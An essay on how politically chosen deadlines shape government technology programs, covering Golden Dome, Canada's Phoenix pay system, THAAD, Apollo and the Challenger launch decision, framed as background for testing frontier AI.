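# Political deadlines in government technology programs, and what they would mean for testing frontier AI

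## How political calendars set dates for state technology programs

A political deadline is a completion or launch date that officials choose to fit an election, a term of office, a law or an anniversary. Engineers then plan backwards from that date, instead of estimating one from how many parts they have to build, how long similar parts took before and how many faults the tests will probably turn up. Governments have set political deadlines for spacecraft, vaccines, websites, nuclear reactors and weapons.

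A political deadline can fall years before the date officials expect a technology to be ready. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned shield of sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit to protect the United States from missiles. In *Remarks on United States Missile Defense and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) said it should be "fully operational before the end of my term", in about three years. Defense One (2025) reported that defense officials had said the space-based weapons would take at least five to seven years to develop.

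### Five kinds of date

Political deadlines have five main sources:

- Election day. Pentagon officials aimed the first major test of Golden Dome at the fourth quarter of 2028, just before the next presidential election, according to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*
- The end of a term. Trump's date for the whole shield is of this kind.
- A date in a law or regulation. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, had to open on October 1, 2013 because a federal regulation set that day for the start of enrollment.
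- The end of a budget year. Many US agencies lose the money they have not committed by September 30.
- An anniversary. The US government wanted three new test reactors to start a chain reaction by July 4, 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence.

A date can have more than one source, and its closeness to an election does not prove a motive. Golden Dome's test may fall in late 2028 because the president's term ends a few weeks later. Officials rarely say that they chose a date to appeal to voters, but outsiders can check whether anyone made an engineering estimate before setting the date, and whether the date matches it.

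The budget year is the easiest of the five to measure because it recurs every twelve months in every agency. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal spending on purchases in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. Information technology projects from the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) reported that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value. The one federal agency that could carry unspent technology money into the next year had neither the spike nor the drop in quality, which suggests that the expiry date itself causes both, though a single agency is limited evidence.

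### Why officials want such dates

A standard election term is four years, while a large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to the start of operations, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). A politician who begins one at the normal pace will usually have left office by the time it opens. A deadline within the term solves that problem for the politician, whether or not it suits the engineering. At the Golden Dome announcement, Trump recalled his campaign promise and spoke of completing a job that Ronald Reagan had begun 40 years earlier. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana told him that the shield would be "an even bigger legacy" than the Space Force, the military branch that Trump created in his first term.

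The same mismatch can also make politicians careless about distant dates. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a hydroelectric dam in eastern Canada, describes how politicians win approval for projects with overoptimistic forecasts and are often out of office by the time anyone can calculate the real result. Some of that optimism is deliberate and some is sincere, but either way, a promise due in fifteen years carries little risk for the politician who makes it. A promise due by the end of the term at least has the advantage that voters can hold the same person to it.

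Deadlines also help programs keep their funding and political support. Three senators spoke at the Golden Dome announcement, and each one's state had a stake in the work: satellites from Fort Wayne in Indiana, space facilities in North Dakota, and ground-based interceptors in Alaska. A budget bill then before Congress included a first payment of $25 billion. When a deadline is near, supporters can expect contracts and visible results soon after they vote. The program's head, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, planned a demonstration every six months to meet the president's timeline, and spoke of "incremental wins along the way", Defense Daily reported.

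Political leaders may also fear that a successor will cancel whatever is unfinished. Governments abandon many projects partway through. *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (2017) uses data on more than 14,000 small projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines, and estimates that a third of those started are never finished. The abandoned projects consumed nearly a fifth of all local government investment. The paper argues that projects go unfinished because political actors who share a limited budget cannot bind themselves, or one another, to finish what they began.

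Like the Ghanaian latrines, Golden Dome's orbital interceptors depend on next year's money. In August 2026 Guetlein warned that the program would likely end without additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. The next month, the Senate majority leader indicated that the money was unlikely to come. By November the program was running on funds it had already committed, and its deputy director argued that a stopgap budget had not slowed it, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). A working system is harder to cancel than a plan, so the backers of a program in this position have good reason to want part of it running before the next inauguration.

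### What gives way when the date cannot

When a project with a fixed date falls behind, its managers have to deliver less, spend more or test less.

A scope cut means meeting a date with less than was first promised, which is not dishonest as long as somebody announces it. Golden Dome has already had one. In 2025 Guetlein said that the president had asked for an operational capability by the summer of 2028, and that this "will not be the final capability", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In September 2026 he divided the program into two stages, which the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes. The stage due by 2028 links existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. Next-generation technologies, including directed energy, are not due until 2035. So when Guetlein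 said in August 2026 that the program was on schedule for 2028, as Aerospace America reported, he could be right about the date even though less was now due by then.

Spending more helps less than one might expect, especially late in a project. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), by the software engineer Fred Brooks, gives the classic explanation. New staff need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. Coordination also grows faster than headcount. If every one of n people must coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team that grows from three to six goes from 3 pairs to 15. Brooks stated his conclusion as a law, which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The law is about software, and extra workers do help with jobs such as harvesting wheat, which can be split among people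 who never need to talk.

Testing a complete system has to wait until the system is complete, so every earlier delay leaves less time for it. Testing is also the easiest thing to cut without anyone noticing, because a missing test shows up only if something breaks, while a missing feature is visible on opening day. Brooks wrote that managers of a late project can trim the task formally, reschedule it, or watch it get "silently trimmed" through hasty design and incomplete testing.

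Suppose that a program has 24 months until a launch date that nobody may move. The plan gives 18 months to building and 6 to testing. Building then runs 20% over:

- Building takes 18 × 1.2 = 21.6 months.
- Testing gets the remaining 24 − 21.6 = 2.4 months.
- The cut in testing is 3.6 months out of 6, or 60%.

A modest overrun in building causes a severe cut in testing because the same 3.6 months are a fifth of the building time and three fifths of the testing time. If the plan allows B months for building and T months for testing, and building overruns by a fraction r, then testing loses a fraction r × B/T of its time. In this program B/T is 3, so an overrun of one third leaves no time for testing.

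The plan in this example allows a reasonable amount of time for testing. Brooks advised giving the last quarter of a software schedule, or 6 months of a 24-month program, to testing the whole system with all its components in hand. He wanted another quarter for earlier tests. Few of the conventionally scheduled projects he examined had set aside half their time for testing, though most ended up spending that much. The 2.4 months also leave less time for testing than they appear to, because the team has to fix whatever the tests find, and nobody knows beforehand how much work that will be.

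The program had no schedule slack, the time between the expected finish of the work and the deadline, because its plan filled all 24 months. If the launch date had been 3.6 months later, the slack would have absorbed the overrun without shortening the six months of testing. Officials who choose a date without looking at an estimate can leave slack only by luck.

Phoenix, the pay system that the Canadian government launched in 2016 for 290,000 employees, shows how budget and schedule pressure can reduce functions and testing, whether or not the launch date is political. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces the problem to 2012, when IBM priced the work at C$274 million against an approved budget of C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, rather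 than ask for more money. In June 2015 they cancelled a pilot with one department because the software had major defects and holding the pilot later would have delayed the launch. Those defects were the best reason to hold a pilot. Nobody tested Phoenix as a whole system. Of the 81 live functions the auditors examined, a fifth had failed testing before launch and were not retested. By June 2017, overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million.

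Canada is now replacing its Phoenix pay system. In January 2026, the responsible department shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid running two systems side by side. In *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system*, the Auditor General of Canada urges the department to identify the risks of the shorter schedule early.

### Orders, and pressure without orders

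The go/no-go decision is the formal decision, shortly before a launch or release, on whether to proceed. Phoenix's executives last briefed the department's top civil servant six days before the first launch. A week before that briefing, the consulting firm Gartner had delivered a report that advised starting with a few departments and keeping the old system running in parallel. The executives did not consider the advice, and their briefing left out important problems. The top civil servant had no independent source of information about the project.

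A president or minister can order a launch over the engineers' objections. Such an order comes from an identifiable person and is often written down. Schedule pressure is the broader push on staff to decide or finish sooner than they would on technical grounds alone. It can exist without an order, because staff can come to apply it to themselves.

The US Army's THAAD missile interceptor program had to put the weapon into service within four years, according to *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. To meet that requirement, managers cut back the ground tests of components, overruled the test staff who objected, and used flight tests to find out whether the design worked. Eight flight tests in a row failed, and development took eight years. GAO attributed the managers' behavior to the way the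 Pentagon funded weapons. Programs had to win their money again in every budget cycle, and officials judged them by their test results. Managers therefore had reason to put off the hardest tests even if nobody told them to, and could be safer not knowing about a problem. The problem has lasted, and in December 2025 GAO was again recommending that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans how to acquire a weapon.

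Sincere belief that a deadline is achievable can have the same effect as fear for the budget. The National Audit Office (2021), Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the managers of Crossrail, a railway under London, missed one milestone after another but continued to believe they could open the line in December 2018. They compressed the schedule to fit that date. The line had still not opened when the office reported in July 2021.

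People find it harder to voice doubts to someone who outranks them. When a reporter asked whether military commanders had requested Golden Dome, Trump answered, "I suggested it, and they all said, 'We love the idea, sir.'" The officers may well have meant it, but one who thought three years was too short would have found it hard to say so then.

The choice of remedy depends on whether people are ordered to meet a date or put the pressure on themselves. A rule that forbids politicians to order a launch would not stop a manager from skipping a test that might give unwelcome results.

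Judging how much harm political deadlines do, and whether they also do some good, requires looking at the record of actual programs. Do programs with political deadlines finish sooner than they otherwise would, or do they deliver less on the day? Why did a fixed date apparently help the Apollo Moon landings and hurt other programs? Do elections and changes of president shift public spending and rule-making in general, or only in a handful of famous cases? Which arrangements have kept the go/no-go decision with the people who know the evidence? The answers now matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments have begun to set dates and review windows for those models, and some people propose that a state should itself direct their development.

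## Apollo and the goal of a Moon landing before 1970

Apollo was the American program that put twelve astronauts on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972. President John F. Kennedy set its deadline on May 25, 1961, when he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". At the time, the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. NASA, the civilian space agency, met the goal with a little over five months to spare, and Apollo became the standard example of a deadline that worked.

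### How Kennedy's date was chosen

Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space when the Soviet Union sent him into orbit on April 12, 1961. Eight days later, President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The motive was political, but the possible years for a Moon landing came from engineers, who had been estimating the date since 1959. Two books titled *Project Apollo* record the main estimates, one by the historian John Logsdon and the other a 2005 memoir by Robert Seamans, who was NASA's general manager at the time.

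| When | Who | First landing |
|---|---|---|
| December 1959 | NASA's long-range plan | After 1970 |
| February 1961 | A NASA working group under George Low | 1968–69 if spacecraft could meet and join in orbit, 1970–71 with one giant rocket |
| March 1961 | Seamans, in a budget memo | 1970 with extra money, 1973 without |
| April 1961 | NASA's reply to Johnson | 1967 at the earliest, with an accelerated effort |
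| Spring 1961 | The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun | 1967 or 1968, with an all-out crash program |

The year 1967 also had political appeal. Two days after Gagarin's flight, Congressman David King told Seamans at a hearing that the Soviets had spoken of a landing in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and asked whether the United States could match it. Seamans answered that NASA was aiming for 1969 or 1970, but that the earlier date might well be achievable.

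A draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967. NASA's administrator, James Webb, telephoned the speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, and asked him to change the date. According to Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, part of his 1970 study of the decision, NASA had learned from Mercury, its first human spaceflight program, that distant targets were hard to meet. They settled on the end of the decade, a phrase Webb and the defense secretary had already used in their recommendation to Johnson. The change gave the agency two more years to solve problems, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*.

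Kennedy's date was only partly a political deadline. He wanted a landing to beat the Soviets, but the date came from an engineering estimate with time added. It did not suit his career either, since a second term would have ended in January 1969, eleven months before the goal expired, whereas a landing in 1967 would have fallen within it. Sorensen recalled in NOVA's *To the Moon; Interview with Theodore Sorensen* that Kennedy's science adviser had warned the president that the United States would probably not beat the Soviets during his time in office.

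NASA had kept late 1967 as its internal target, but in the autumn of 1962 Kennedy asked Webb whether 1966 was possible. Webb replied that 1967 already required "a vigorous and driving effort" and that 1966 would require a "crash, high-risk effort" and a lot more money immediately. He offered to try if Kennedy judged it to be in the national interest, but Kennedy left the schedule unchanged.

### The slack, and what it cost

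NASA's leaders had about two years of slack in the schedule, because their internal target was late 1967 and the public one was late 1969. Their slack in the budget is harder to measure. Low's working group had estimated the cost of a landing at $7 billion, but that left out much of the ground facilities and all of Gemini, the two-person program that rehearsed techniques for Apollo. NASA then told Johnson that its full ten-year plan would cost $33.7 billion through 1970. That figure also covered science probes and satellites, so the difference between the two estimates does not measure Apollo's margin.

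Congress quickly raised NASA's budget, by 89% in the first year after the speech and by another 101% in the second. The budget peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal year 1965. By the end of 1965, about 377,000 contractor staff were working for the agency, up from 57,000 in 1961. According to Seamans, Apollo at its height took 32% of federal spending on research and development. He also writes that Webb used the deadline to protect this funding, telling congressional committees that even a small cut would end the chance of a landing within the decade.

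Both kinds of slack ran out. In December 1966 von Braun suggested in a magazine interview that a landing might come in 1968. Webb was annoyed and sent him a memo saying the program had "so little room to make adjustments" and "no financial margins". By then Apollo's managers were saying publicly that a landing before the second half of 1969 would be difficult.

More money would probably not have brought the landing much sooner. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, an analysis of a 1962 argument between Kennedy and Webb over priorities, concludes that the last item to be ready was the lunar module, the small craft that carried two astronauts down to the surface. No module capable of landing was available until the summer of 1969. Its designers had to solve basic technical problems, and extra staff would not have solved them sooner.

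### Testing the whole rocket at once

In September 1963 two NASA engineers, John Disher and Del Tischler, reviewed the program for its new head, George Mueller. They concluded that NASA was unlikely to reach the Moon within the decade "with acceptable risk", and that the first attempt would probably come in late 1971. Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, found their briefing unsatisfactory. By some accounts he asked for the material to be destroyed so that nobody else would learn of it. The episode suggests that realistic estimates can become unwelcome once a president has announced a date.

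Mueller took the estimate seriously and changed the test plan. Von Braun's team in Alabama was used to testing a rocket one stage at a time, flying a live first stage with dummy stages on top, then adding a live second stage, and so on. On October 31, 1963, Mueller sent the Apollo centers a message, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), telling them to go "all-up". The Saturn V, the three-stage Moon rocket, would fly with every stage live and a spacecraft on top from its first launch. The Air Force had already used this method on its Minuteman missile.

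Under the plan, if the first stage failed, the engineers would lose the whole vehicle and learn nothing about the upper stages. Von Braun's staff were incredulous. But he recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (1975) that they had trouble defending the old method when they looked at it closely. Water is much denser than the liquid hydrogen that the upper stages burned, so a rocket with water as ballast would be shorter than the real one and would behave differently in the air. Filling the dummy stages with liquid hydrogen would fix that, but then the engineers might as well burn it and test the engines too. Von Braun agreed to the plan on condition that NASA also prepared fallback positions.

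An October 1962 schedule called for six uncrewed Saturn V flights. Mueller cut the number to three, and NASA flew two. Von Braun later wrote that without all-up testing the first landing could not have come as early as 1969. An editor's note to Mueller's message says only that the decision saved "at least several months".

Managers of late projects usually cut testing. Mueller also cut test flights, but he did so openly and six years before the deadline, which left von Braun time to object. The flights he kept tested the complete vehicle, a kind of test that managers of late projects tend to drop.

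The first Saturn V met all its test objectives on November 9, 1967. On the second flight, on April 4, 1968, each of the three stages had a separate failure. That same month, with the end of the decade approaching, Webb approved putting a crew on the third flight, as NASA's *55 Years Ago* recounts.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown for a February 21 launch, sealed in an Apollo capsule on top of an unfueled rocket in Florida. A fire broke out in the cabin, which held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. All three men died of asphyxiation in less than a minute.

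NASA persuaded President Johnson to let it run the investigation itself, through a review board with members from inside and outside the agency. The board reported on April 5 that the test conditions had been "extremely hazardous". The crew could not have escaped, because pressure built up inside and they lost consciousness soon after the cabin ruptured. The board also found deficiencies in the capsule's "design, workmanship, and quality control".

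NASA already knew some of this. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, led a review of North American Aviation, the company that built the capsule. He wrote to its president that he could find no "substantial basis for confidence in future performance". Webb first heard of the document when a senator asked him about it at a hearing after the fire. Mueller told the same hearing that no such report existed, apparently because he thought of it as a set of notes. Logsdon reports that Webb came to believe his senior officials had filtered the information that reached him.

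The evidence that the deadline contributed directly to the fire is circumstantial. By then the schedule had no slack left, and North American was in trouble with both the capsule and the rocket's second stage. The Space Review's *Déjà vu all over again* counts the fire among the accidents in which pressure to show progress led NASA to treat risks as routine. A simpler explanation is that hardly anybody saw the danger. The astronaut Frank Borman, who sat on the review board, said that he would have entered the capsule that day without concern. Fires in pure oxygen had killed people before, so NASA could have known better. Hurry may have made its engineers less likely to look for such a hazard, but the board's main findings do not establish that it did.

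No Apollo crew flew until October 11, 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. North American corrected the capsule's faults under the close supervision of George Low, who took over the spacecraft office. Webb threatened to move the contracts elsewhere unless North American replaced the head of its space division, which it did. Engineers reduced the combustible material and provided better means of escape, and NASA encouraged anyone to challenge a design at any time. Congress created a permanent safety panel.

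The stand-down delayed the capsule, but it may have delayed the landing by little, since the lunar module was not ready until 1969 anyway.

### Apollo 8 goes to the Moon early

Delays to the lunar module nearly made NASA miss its deadline. By August 1968, the module meant for the next Saturn V flight, a test in Earth orbit, had so many problems that the flight looked likely to slip to February or March 1969. That delay would have made a landing in 1969 improbable. On August 9, Low proposed sending the capsule to the Moon in December without a lunar module and testing the module afterwards.

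The heads of the main NASA centers met that afternoon and liked the idea. Webb, who was in Vienna, was shocked when he heard of it, but he and Mueller soon accepted the reasoning. They let staff prepare for a flight to the Moon, but would not commit NASA to it until Apollo 7, the first crewed flight of the redesigned capsule, had succeeded in Earth orbit. Apollo 7 did so in October.

Mueller kept raising objections, warning in November that if the crew died, the public might see "a precipitous, risky venture where the propaganda value is the only gain". NASA polled the heads of the contractor companies on November 10, and its acting administrator, Thomas Paine, approved the flight on November 11 after three rounds of meetings. Apollo 8 left on December 21 and circled the Moon for 20 hours.

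The documented reason for the change was the end-of-decade deadline. Paine approved the change six days after a presidential election, but the election does not seem to have influenced him. Soviet competition may have mattered more. The CIA had estimated in April that the Soviets might try to send people around the Moon late that year or in 1969, although Logsdon finds little direct evidence that this influenced Apollo's managers.

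The process was careful, but Apollo 8's flight was more dangerous than it looked. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so the same explosion on the way to the Moon would almost certainly have killed its crew.

NASA did not take every shortcut it considered. Mueller wanted Apollo 10 to attempt the landing in May 1969. Others insisted on a rehearsal, partly because Apollo 10's lunar module was too heavy to land and partly because the crew and mission managers wanted the practice. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969.

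### Soyuz 1 and the Soviet anniversary

On April 23, 1967, three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. Earlier uncrewed flights had gone badly. One of the spacecraft's two solar panels failed to open, controllers ended the mission early, and Komarov died the next day when his parachute failed.

Logsdon writes that the Soviets originally hoped to send cosmonauts around the Moon in a modified Soyuz in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution that autumn, and that Komarov's death delayed the tests. That plan gave the program reason to hurry its first Soyuz flights, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the April date for a celebration. Popular accounts draw a more direct link to the anniversary. In the best-known version, engineers had listed 203 faults and Soviet leaders launched anyway to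 celebrate. This version is weak evidence for an order from the top, because it depends heavily on the memories of one former KGB officer, published three decades later.

Soviet leaders could also refuse a risk. In November 1968 an uncrewed Soviet capsule flew around the Moon and had several failures that would have killed a crew. The cosmonauts in line for the next flight asked the Politburo for permission to go in early December, ahead of Apollo 8, but never received it.

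### What Apollo proves about deadlines

Mueller adopted all-up testing and Low rearranged the flights because both were trying to land before 1970. If Disher and Tischler were right that the old plan led to a first attempt in late 1971, these changes and others saved about two years. NASA might have saved some of that time without a deadline, since Mueller already knew all-up testing from missiles and it also saved money.

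But Apollo started with advantages that few programs with fixed dates have. Logsdon concluded in 1970 that a commitment of this kind should begin only when leaders can be fairly confident that the goal is feasible. Low's group had told NASA in February 1961 that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough. Logsdon's other conditions were earlier political debate, a crisis that makes action possible, and leaders with the skill to use it. Golden Dome would have trouble meeting the feasibility condition, because its date is years earlier than defense officials expected for its space-based weapons.

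Chance also helped the goal survive. In November 1963 the Senate voted to cut $612 million from NASA's budget request, and White House budget staff were asking whether to back away from the goal. Kennedy had recently proposed a joint expedition with the Soviets. After he was assassinated that month, the program became a kind of memorial to him, and the idea of backing away disappeared.

The goal also gave NASA little basis for requesting money for anything after the landing. In August 1968, before anyone had flown on a Saturn V, Webb began to shut down production of the rocket because no further missions needed it. The government later cancelled three of the planned landings.

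NASA may also have learned the wrong lesson from Apollo's success. Harry Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, describes an early calculation by Apollo's planners that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely from the Moon. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and the agency stopped calculating them. When Apollo then lost nobody in space, its managers concluded that risk analysis was too pessimistic and that good engineering was enough. Jones, an engineer at NASA, argues that this belief led to a needlessly dangerous space shuttle and was the ultimate cause of its two fatal accidents. The first claim is more convincing than the second, which is probably too strong because tight budgets also pushed the shuttle's designers toward risky choices.

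The managers' conclusion was a mistake because Apollo flew only 11 crews into space, too few to rule out a 10% chance of losing the crew on each flight. At that level of risk, the chance of losing none would have been 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The record does refute the early calculation, which implied that about ten crews would die for each one that returned.

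## Schedule pressure on the space shuttle: Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle was a reusable American spacecraft that carried crews and cargo into orbit from 1981 to 2011. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two seven-person crews, on Challenger in January 1986 and on Columbia in February 2003. Apollo had one public deadline, years away, whereas the shuttle's managers had a full calendar of launches, and delaying one flight often delayed several others. Neither investigation found that a politician had ordered a launch, so the accidents help show whether a schedule can do harm without such an order.

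### The promised flight rate

NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would be cheap, and it could be cheap only if it flew often. James Fletcher, NASA's administrator in the early 1970s, first quoted 60 flights a year. Jones cites one of Fletcher's subordinates, who recalled a feeling that one wrong word about costs would kill the program.

The shuttle's actual flight rate never came close to the planned rate. Most of the figures below come from the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. President Ronald Reagan appointed the commission, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers.

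| Basis | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| Fletcher's first promise | 60 |
| NASA's 1985 projection for 1990 | 24 |
| Schedule for 1986 | 15 |
| Flown in 1985 | 9 |

Even nine flights strained the program. NASA had received only 65% of the spare parts it needed, so technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Some contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Flights also came too close together for engineers to learn from one before preparing the next. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on January 15, 1986, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found new damage to the seals in that shuttle's boosters.

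The flight rate was not strictly a political deadline, since it named no single day. But it came from promises NASA had needed to make, and the commission found no sign that anyone had based it on the staff and equipment available. Some dates had nothing to do with politics. NASA planned to launch two probes toward Jupiter in May 1986, when the planets would be suitably aligned, and would have to wait a year if it missed that chance. In the rush, managers left safety improvements out of the rocket stages that would carry the probes. After the accident, NASA allotted more than $75 million to upgrade those stages.

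### The night before Challenger's launch

NASA had planned to launch Challenger on January 22. Managers postponed the launch three times, first mainly because the previous flight had run late and then because of a bad weather forecast. On January 27 the crew were strapped in when a hatch handle jammed. By the time technicians had fixed it, crosswinds at the emergency runway were over the limit, and managers called off the attempt. They rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C).

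The cold worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between a booster's stacked steel segments. At ignition, the pressure inside bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second to hold back the burning gas. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The second ring was meant as a backup, but NASA had officially stopped counting on it in December 1982.

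At 8:45 p.m. the Thiokol engineers presented their case by telephone to managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C). The rings had been at that temperature on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, when jet-black soot blew past the first ring.

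The Marshall managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He argued that with a 53°F limit, NASA might not be able to fly until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later told the Rogers Commission that his team had ended up trying to prove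 that the booster would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

They had better evidence than they realized. When the managers compared O-ring damage with temperature, they looked only at flights that had suffered damage, and those were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

- At 66°F or above, 3 of 20 flights had damage.
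- At 63°F or below, all 4 flights had damage.

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(7,4)/C(24,4) = 35/10,626, or about 1 in 300. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done this analysis.

### Who did not know

Under NASA's rules, launch decisions went up a chain from the contractor to Marshall, then to the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director did not hear of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The launch director testified that he would have stopped it if he had known. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, told the commission that the decision not to pass the matter up was his.

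At about 11:30 that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the seals were a matter for his level of management, which had resolved it. At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director much the same. The crew heard about the ice on the launch pad, but according to the Rogers Commission nobody told them of any concern about the effect of cold on the shuttle.

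Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. on January 28. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds into the flight. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, contrary to their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

### The State of the Union address

Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening. The crew included Christa McAuliffe, a New Hampshire teacher who was going to give lessons from orbit. The press soon reported rumors that the White House had wanted her in space in time for the speech, perhaps with a live link to the crew.

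The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA officials faced no outside pressure when they decided to launch. It questioned everyone who had played a key part in the decision, and each denied under oath that anyone outside had pressed for a launch. Many people with smaller roles said the same in sworn statements. Investigators also interviewed the staff who would have had to arrange a live link, and all said that no such plan existed. NASA did not schedule broadcasts in a crew's first 48 hours, and McAuliffe's televised lessons were due on the fourth day.

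These findings rule out a live link more firmly than a simpler motive, which was to let Reagan praise McAuliffe in his speech. That required only a successful launch. NASA had suggested such a passage to the White House earlier in January, as newspapers reported that March. The commission also relied on statements from people who had reason to deny any pressure, and Reagan, whose staff were under suspicion, had appointed it. It did show some independence from NASA when it asked early on that anyone involved in the launch decision be kept off the agency's internal investigating teams, a request quoted in *Voyage Into History* (Harwood, 1986).

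The events of January 27 are better evidence against a White House order to launch than the denials are. The people who pressed Thiokol were project managers at Marshall, and the officials above them did not know about the dispute. An order would have had to bypass both Aldrich and Moore. NASA had also called off a launch because of wind when the speech was only a day away. Boisjoly, who had good reason to look for someone to blame, testified that he felt his managers were under great pressure. When a commissioner asked where it came from, he pointed to the comments from NASA's side of the call.

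Some people remained unconvinced, including Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst who had warned about the O-rings in 1985 and later wrote a book blaming White House pressure for the launch. His case is circumstantial. Still, someone at Marshall may have had the speech in mind that night, and no inquiry could easily prove otherwise.

The commission did document political influence on shuttle crew assignments. NASA added Representative Bill Nelson of Florida to the previous flight late in its preparation. To make room, it moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer from the Hughes Aircraft Company, to Challenger three months before its launch. A manager in Houston testified that his staff had complained about such late changes, but that "the political aspects of the decision are so overwhelming" that the complaints carried little weight.

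Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pressed NASA's managers at the hearings on why warnings did not get from one level to the next. He also wanted to know how the agency had come to think the shuttle was so safe. In an appendix to the report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

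### Pressure or habit?

One explanation for the launch is production pressure, meaning that managers had promised more flights than they could deliver and took a risk to stay on schedule. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, instead attributes the launch to what she called the normalization of deviance. A team sees a result that the design does not allow, studies it and decides it is tolerable. That decision becomes the baseline for judging the next result, which may be a little worse. The people involved follow the rules at each step and do not think they are gambling.

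The history of the O-rings fits this description closely. The designers expected no damage to the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. By March 1984, reviewers were accepting erosion of up to 0.090 inches because a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory. In April 1985, a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. NASA then formally barred further launches until the problem was resolved, but Mulloy waived this restriction six times in a row. Feynman called this way of reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette."

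Several facts favor Vaughan's account over a simple story of managers rushing to launch:

- NASA began to accept the damage when the shuttle was flying only two or three times a year, well before the rush of 1985.
- Engineers accepted it too. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who argued hardest against the launch at the Florida site, had asked NASA in December to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although work on a fix was unfinished. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures.
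- Managers had just delayed Challenger repeatedly for other reasons.

But the habit of accepting damage explains the night of January 27 less well. Reviewers had justified earlier flights by saying the damage was within past experience. The forecast temperature was far outside that experience, so by their own reasoning this launch should have been harder to approve. Instead, the Marshall managers demanded proof that launching was dangerous, which Lund and Boisjoly said was the opposite of a normal review. Mulloy's remark about April was also plainly about the schedule.

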